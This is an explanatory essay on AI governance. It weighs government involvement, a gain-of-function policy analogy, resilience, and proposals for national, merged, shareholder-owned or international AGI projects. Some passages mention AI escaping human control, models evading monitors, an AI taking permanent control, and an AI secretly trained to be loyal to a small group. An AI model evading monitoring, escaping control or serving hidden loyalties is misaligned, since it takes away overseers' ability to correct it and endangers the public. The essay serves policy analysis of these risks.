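*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the answer depends on how and how soon governments get involved. Yudkowsky and Soares often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to solve the problem, so each side can leave the danger to the other. An adviser told them in June 2025 that Congress mostly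 didn't believe the companies' statements that they were working on superintelligence. They also warn that officials may misunderstand the problem entirely and treat AI as an ordinary technology that needs protection from too much regulation.

In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares saw nothing close to a serious government response. Governments have done much more since then, but most of it concerns hacking, so their complaint still largely holds for AI that escapes human control. If each side expects the other to deal with the danger, more contact between them should help.

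### The argument from dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research poses a harder challenge to the case for engaging agencies early. In this research, scientists give a virus or another pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. The US government still funded it for years after Covid, which some people suspect began with a laboratory accident. Ending it should have been much easier than controlling AGI, because the research depended heavily on public grants, made little money and had few powerful defenders. It is unclear why governments that failed to stop it would do better against a huge industry that promises wealth and military power.

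One possible reply is that few people in Washington had worked hard to stop the research, so its survival is weak evidence about an issue with many active campaigners. States may also care most about threats to their own power. Covid killed millions of people but, if anything, gave governments more power over their citizens, whereas a rival's AGI could threaten a government itself. The United States already treats AI differently in at least one respect, by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China at considerable cost to American companies. These points show only that officials are less likely to ignore AGI, not that they would respond to it wisely.

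The example has also changed, because in July 2026 the government ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy bans funding for seven kinds of work, including making pathogens spread more easily and recreating extinct ones such as the 1918 influenza virus, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. An independent board will review doubtful projects, which the funding agencies used to do themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life science grants for up to five years.

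The government can therefore act, but it may act late and imprecisely. Concern about research on risky pathogens is decades old. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will add confusion. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025, and the pauses remain in force. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

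The policy also works mainly through federal grants. The administration wants to cover privately funded research too, but 虎嗅网 says this would need a new law from Congress. AGI developers pay for their own research, so a similar funding ban would hardly affect them. The virus case is no longer good evidence that governments can't act against risky research. But it does suggest that officials need early technical advice to write precise rules, and would need other powers to apply them to AGI.

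### Where governments are competent

Some government agencies do difficult technical work well. Readers of *Elites and AI* mention the government's weather forecasters, earthquake researchers and disease researchers, all of whom the forecaster Nate Silver treats favourably in a book. Another example is a group of analysts who helped New York City decide which buildings most needed a fire inspection. One reader suggests giving AI to a "boring government department" full of people with doctorates in a field where it is one of the best employers.

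These examples have helpful features that AGI may lack. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, and can learn from thousands of past forecasts. A team that studies loss of control has no comparable record of escaped AIs to learn from. Earthquakes are a closer comparison, because large ones are rare and nobody can predict exactly when they will happen. Seismologists are still useful because they can estimate which areas face the most danger, and engineers can design buildings accordingly.

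An AI agency could aim for something similar. It could measure how often current models evade a monitor and recommend safeguards that don't depend on an exact forecast, even if it couldn't say when an AI will become dangerous. It would also need to give good researchers a reason to work there. The NSA has long attracted good mathematicians interested in codes, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested dozens of models, but neither shows that a government could recruit enough experts on every danger from AGI.

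The record since 2025 is better than we would expect if engaging agencies were useless, at least for hacking and cryptography. The claim that it is useless would be more convincing if a capable agency learned about a danger early, had the legal power to act, and still did nothing. So far, no agency has been tested in this way by an AI that tries to escape control.

### Talking to the wrong people

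Even if governments can act competently, a security agency may be the wrong place to start. A company decides how to train and release its next model, so it can adopt a new safeguard without waiting for anyone. Anthropic introduced its 14-day waiting rule this way, although one company's caution doesn't restrain the others.

Only legislators can create a duty that doesn't depend on one administration's preferences. They respond to voters, so public arguments can matter more than a private briefing. The atomic scientists achieved more with their open campaign after the war than with their secret petition during it. The main disadvantage of a public campaign is that it can't use secret evidence. It may also take years.

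If the main danger is a race between countries, other countries matter most, and the objection is to talking only to agencies at home. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that either the United States or China may fear subjugation if it thinks the other is about to reach superintelligence. He recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. An American testing agency can't provide these by itself, but two governments can hardly agree on inspections without agencies that know what to inspect.

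The right audience therefore depends on what someone wants:

| Aim | Who can provide it |
|---|---|
| A safer method of training or releasing the next model | The developer |
| A test that uses secret knowledge of weapons | A security agency |
| A lasting duty on every American developer | Congress |
| A limit that China also observes | The two governments |
| Better protection for hospitals and power companies | Their operators, software suppliers and civilian agencies |

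This objection would be right about agencies in general if their staff mostly agreed with outsiders but lacked the power to do what outsiders asked. That is already true of CAISI on one important question, because the NSA sets the threshold for covered models. For secret tests, however, companies and voters can't replace an agency.

### Resilience instead of control

The last row of the table reflects a broader disagreement about what governments should try to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. A resilient society can absorb an attack or accident and recover, whoever built the AI involved. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't think limits on a few developers will be enough.

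Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet. In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani criticised both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They say that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the first group's belief with its chief executives. They would rather reform existing institutions, which they regard as an important source of stability.

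An example with invented numbers shows why resilience is attractive. Suppose that criminals use AI to cause ten serious incidents a year, each costing $1 billion. Limits on developers that prevent half the incidents would save $5 billion a year. Better defences that halve the damage from each incident would save the same amount. Using both would cut the annual cost from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. But if a model as capable as the restricted ones becomes free to download, the limits may stop working, while the defences would still halve the damage.

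Resilience can also appeal to officials who see AI as a contest between countries. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that the value of AI depends on how much benefit is left after losses from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A country that adopts AI quickly but suffers repeated damaging incidents could be worse off than a more careful rival. This argument gives officials a reason to invest in safety even if they want to keep racing.

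The advice still involves the state. The June order on model testing already gave CISA the job of improving local cybersecurity. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a method for assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is to advanced AI, had contributors from Britain's AI Security Institute. Someone who cares about resilience may therefore need to talk to more agencies than someone who wants limits on developers. These agencies will include health departments and electricity regulators as well as the NSA.

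Resilience would be the better priority if dangerous abilities kept spreading despite controls, and if the harm came as separate incidents that people could recover from. There is some evidence for the first condition, since ARIA has already abandoned its hope that companies might refrain from making dangerous AI openly available. The second is much less certain, because a society can't recover from an AI that takes permanent control, even with resilience measures such as backups of hospital data.

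Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such an AI would appear as suddenly as many forecasts assume. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks where success is easy to check and its abilities on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and will have to do so often because the results could quickly go out of date.

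Even where resilience is possible, it can take longer to build than a new danger takes to arrive. For example, the move to post-quantum encryption is slow, although the new standards already exist.

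## Should a government run or merge AGI projects itself?

If people persuade a government to take AGI seriously, it may want to build AGI itself. It could set up a centralised project, which it would run or oversee in place of several competing ones, or it could take over existing companies. People who talk to officials early need to know whether they would want either outcome.

### Calls for a state project

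The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers had to serve the project before other customers. Neither step concerns safety. The commission defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which many writers would call superintelligence.

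Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the programme, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings had with industry. So the proposal was closer to public purchasing on a huge scale than to nationalisation, and the companies would not have to merge. Asked about people losing control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks, but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. That answer does not help if neither government can control it. His argument for urgency was also weak, because he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, which would justify hurrying no matter what China was doing.

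By November 2026 Kuiken was the commission's vice chair, according to the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. The AI proposals Radio Free Asia describes from that report are much narrower. They include security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, and a requirement that companies show, before exporting advanced chips to China, that the sales won't leave American buyers short.

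Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the state to take over the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and argues that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or exaggerating to attract investors. When some readers took the column for a call to bail the companies out, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He sees the question as whether the people or the companies are sovereign, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take the companies over.

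The law is a serious obstacle to nationalizing AI companies. Rozenshtein found it unclear whether officials could even use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic retrain a model, and taking ownership would go much further. Congress could pass a new law, but the government has to pay for property it takes, and at their 2026 valuations OpenAI and Anthropic would together cost more than $1.7 trillion. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalization only if investors reject the companies, which would greatly reduce the price. Schneier and Sanders want models that serve democratic values instead of profit.

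Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but the nationalisation he proposes would give that state their models. David Sacks, who disagrees with Ackerman about most things, made a similar complaint in June, warning that nationalisation would speed up "corporate-government fusion" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Sacks was attacking a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and use them to vote, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans. A fund with large stakes in every leading developer might be able to make them all slow down without merging them, but whoever controlled the fund would also have influence over the whole industry.

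### One project or several?

A state could own several AI companies and let them compete, so merging them requires a separate argument. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine that argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think merging could either ease or worsen the race with China and the risk of theft, and that it would concentrate power, though perhaps only a little.

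A merger would remove much of the reason competing companies have to hurry and neglect safety. The gain may be smaller than it seems, because teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because rivals look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

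The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. By pooling its chips, the United States could get further ahead, which would give it more time to stop and deal with a dangerous model. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a merged American project could lose time to bureaucracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States starts 12 months ahead. Pooling chips gains it 6 months, bureaucracy and lost innovation cost it 4, and a Chinese merger gains China 5:

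12 + 6 − 4 − 5 = 9 months

The merger has shortened the lead it was meant to extend. If China gained only 1 month, the American lead would grow to 13.

A longer lead is useful only if someone uses it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that politicians who had merged the companies to beat China would find it hard to order a pause. They also worry that China might try to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

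Merging AGI projects would plausibly slow the work. A project with one leadership is more likely to bet on one approach, whereas DARPA spreads its money across several. Moving thousands of staff under new management and new security rules would also take time. The delay might appeal to people who want AGI to arrive later, but bureaucracy would also slow safety research, and the delay may come years before extra time would be most valuable.

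The deciding issue for Hadshar and Davidson is power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outside experts could notice and expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models because no rival would be offering better ones, so the rest of the world might have to manage with much weaker AI. It would probably also be closer to the government, because the President's attention would not be split among several projects.

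In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Someone might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and with no other leading developer, few people would have the skill to detect it. The project's founders could write rules to prevent this, such as requiring it to sell access to its models, publish its risk assessments, and stay out of politics and the media. But as a monopoly, the project might break its own rules without consequences, and it wouldn't need to sell good products to survive, as a company with competitors does. Still, if one company would have pulled far ahead anyway, a well-designed public project might add little to the concentration of power.

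Theft is the subject on which merging looks most attractive. Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their model weights to a thief, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A single project with the same 10% chance of theft would be much safer, and it could probably afford better security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and it would lose its advantage if the extra attacks raised its chance of theft above 41%. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think merging is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would try harder. They also see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't help several companies protect themselves.

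They tentatively conclude that merging would probably be bad, because the danger from concentrated power outweighs uncertain gains on the other two counts. They are more confident that nobody should feel sure merging would be good. Their conclusion also depends on how they compare the dangers, and they put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals people didn't intend) below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher, and who expects a merged project to slow down when it matters, could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger.

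Later events give some support to their claim that racing can ease without a merger. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in September in pledging to slow development, and paused training of its most capable models. But these steps were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two AI safety bills through Congress. If Congress never regulates the companies, the alternative to a single project is several projects that can resume racing at any time.

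### A single project that only trains base models

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which a central project would only pre-train models and test them for safety. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them to particular uses and sell access.

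This would end the race to train the largest model while keeping some of the competition that gives customers cheap and varied services. The project would have less money and fewer contacts with customers than a full monopoly, and so less power. But it would still have the best model before anyone else, and someone would have to make it keep sharing its models. The companies could also add dangerous abilities when they adapted a model, so testers would have to check the finished products as well as the base model.

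Several companies might achieve the same result while staying independent if they needed a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson think that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. A monopoly with strong checks could be better than a carelessly regulated race, but without those checks it could be worse than several well-regulated companies.

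### Open global investment

A different way to limit one government's power is to give much of the world a financial interest in AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary corporations develop AGI, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. He thinks the industry is already fairly close to this model, so his proposal is partly an argument against nationalisation.

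Bostrom would encourage even rival governments to buy shares in the company, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. He hopes that a country with a share of the profits and some votes would feel less need to race or sabotage the project.

Managers would decide what to build and sell, under a board that the shareholders elect, but the votes need not match the money. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the others might be only for founders, or for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. Suppose the company issues 900,000 class A shares, 99,000 class B and 1,000 class C:

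| Class | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 900,000 | 31% |
| B | 9.9% | 990,000 | 34% |
| C | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 35% |

If the company issued another 1,000 class C shares, class C holders would have a majority of the votes but only about 0.2% of the profits. Wide ownership therefore doesn't guarantee wide control, because control depends heavily on who gets the class C shares.

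Bostrom relies on the host government to prevent abuse by the company. The government could block a dangerous product, stop the company from developing more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting staff. He would also have the government promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to abuse its own power by nationalising the company, imposing punitive taxes or forcing foreign shareholders to sell. The company could put some data centres abroad, where the host government couldn't easily seize them. Rich and powerful shareholders at home would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

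He adds a technical safeguard that works like a group veto. Several countries each hold a secret key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but three couldn't.

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, if one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared control of AGI equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be:

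1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares, which is slightly less unequal. The comparison assumes that influence is proportional to share ownership, but the special voting classes in his example would make influence more unequal than ownership. Under this comparison, a poor American also has a vote in the national project but perhaps no shares in the company.

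The hardest problem is the relationship with the host government. If AI improves very quickly, Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow, so officials might have to work inside the company and perhaps become its partners. That would put the government in a good position to take over the company just when it had become most valuable. He therefore suggests extra protection for shareholders, but a pledge from one administration may not bind the next. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic under the company's limits on military use, then demanded that it drop them.

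The model works with one company or several, and Bostrom doesn't say which is better. A single company with a large lead could slow down more easily, but to create one, the government might have to suspend competition law and help a company buy its rivals. This would bring back many of the dangers that worry Hadshar and Davidson, although a state agency would not own the merged company.

### An international project

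Governments could also own AGI together. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill designs a project based on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded to build a worldwide satellite network. Its members owned shares, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested in the system and used it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers this precedent to the Manhattan Project or CERN, Europe's physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than war or pure science.

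MacAskill's project would have nine founding members. Five would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that stay out but follow the rules, and later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

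The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, a drawback MacAskill accepts because a large lead would let the project stop for months at the most dangerous stage. Members would also agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a member would need approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and would have to let inspectors check that the model couldn't do much AI research by itself.

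Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means the United States and at least five others. The United States would be 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds of the votes, so it would need nearly all the other founders' votes or support from other countries. No decision could pass if the United States opposed it.

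The first of these checks has a possible gap. Companies and individuals can buy shares but can't vote with them. If they bought the whole 23%, and shares without votes didn't count towards the total, the American share of the vote would be:

52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds. The only check on major decisions would then be the founders' agreement, which the draft treaty does not require. This mistake would be simple for negotiators to correct, but a government in a hurry could easily miss it.

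MacAskill adds physical checks in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect stored weights better than weights in use, because a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it. MacAskill doubts the United States would accept the kill switches. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if others broke the agreement.

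He thinks the United States might join to share the cost, secure its chip supply and recruit foreign researchers. The other founders could also threaten to withhold equipment. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. Such threats seem far-fetched today, but a country that expected AGI soon might fear losing all its influence if it did nothing.

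MacAskill tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project because several governments would restrain one another. But he worries that it would be more bureaucratic than regulated private companies, make worse decisions and concentrate more power. He became more hesitant about the plan after writing the first version, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

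### The four arrangements compared

The judgements in this table assume a reasonably competent version of each arrangement. Any of them could turn out much worse.

| | One US state project | Several regulated companies | Open global investment | International project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pools chips, but may lose time to bureaucracy | Fast unless the law slows it | Much as now, or faster if the state backs one company | Slow to set up, then very large training runs |
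| Safety | Could pause, but may race China | Depends on strict rules for every company | Depends on the host's rules; easier to pause with one company | Most room to pause, if no rival is close |
| Security against theft | Strong defences, but a prime target | More targets, with uneven defences | Data centres abroad give thieves more places to try | Divided weights help, but more countries have access |
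| Concentration of power | Highest | Lowest, unless one company gets far ahead | Divided between company, host and investors, with more for the rich | A monopoly, with checks on its American majority |
| Feasibility | Needs Congress, a lot of money and willing researchers | Closest to the present, but needs a law | Also close, except for the guarantees to foreigners | Very low unless a crisis changes opinion |

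No arrangement is best in every row. The two arrangements that put a single project under government control do best if the main danger is a race that leaves no time for safety, while the two that keep private companies do best if it is a government, or a small group inside one, that has AGI and no rivals.

### What early engagement changes

The choice of agency affects which of these outcomes becomes more likely. Briefing American security officials about decisive military advantage gives them a good argument for a national project, whatever the briefer intends. Helping CAISI test models, or helping Congress write a workable law, tends to make a national project less likely. If officials already have inspectors and legal powers when a frightening model appears, they have less reason to take over the company that made it.

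The open global investment model needs a government to promise early that it won't seize a company, because it gives up little by promising this before anyone badly wants to seize one. Congress and the Treasury, which leads reviews of foreign investment, would matter more than the NSA. Close work with security agencies may even rule the model out, because security clearances come with limits on foreign influence. A cleared company would struggle to sell many voting shares to foreign governments, especially China's.

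People who want an international project have to talk to other governments too. MacAskill would like a group of democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, which would give them more bargaining power. He also suggests making political leaders more aware that AI might soon improve extremely fast. This is risky, because a President who became convinced of it might decide that the United States should build AGI alone. The risk seems more worth taking if the Netherlands, Japan and the other democracies already have a joint offer ready.

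Early work can also improve a state project that its critics would prefer not to have. Hadshar and Davidson agree that if a merger is coming anyway, it is better to start working on a good version sooner. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists features that such a version might need. One is a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage and is separate from the people managing that risk. Another is a set of plans for responding to the theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI. Officials who had to create a project within weeks of a crisis would have little time to develop these features.
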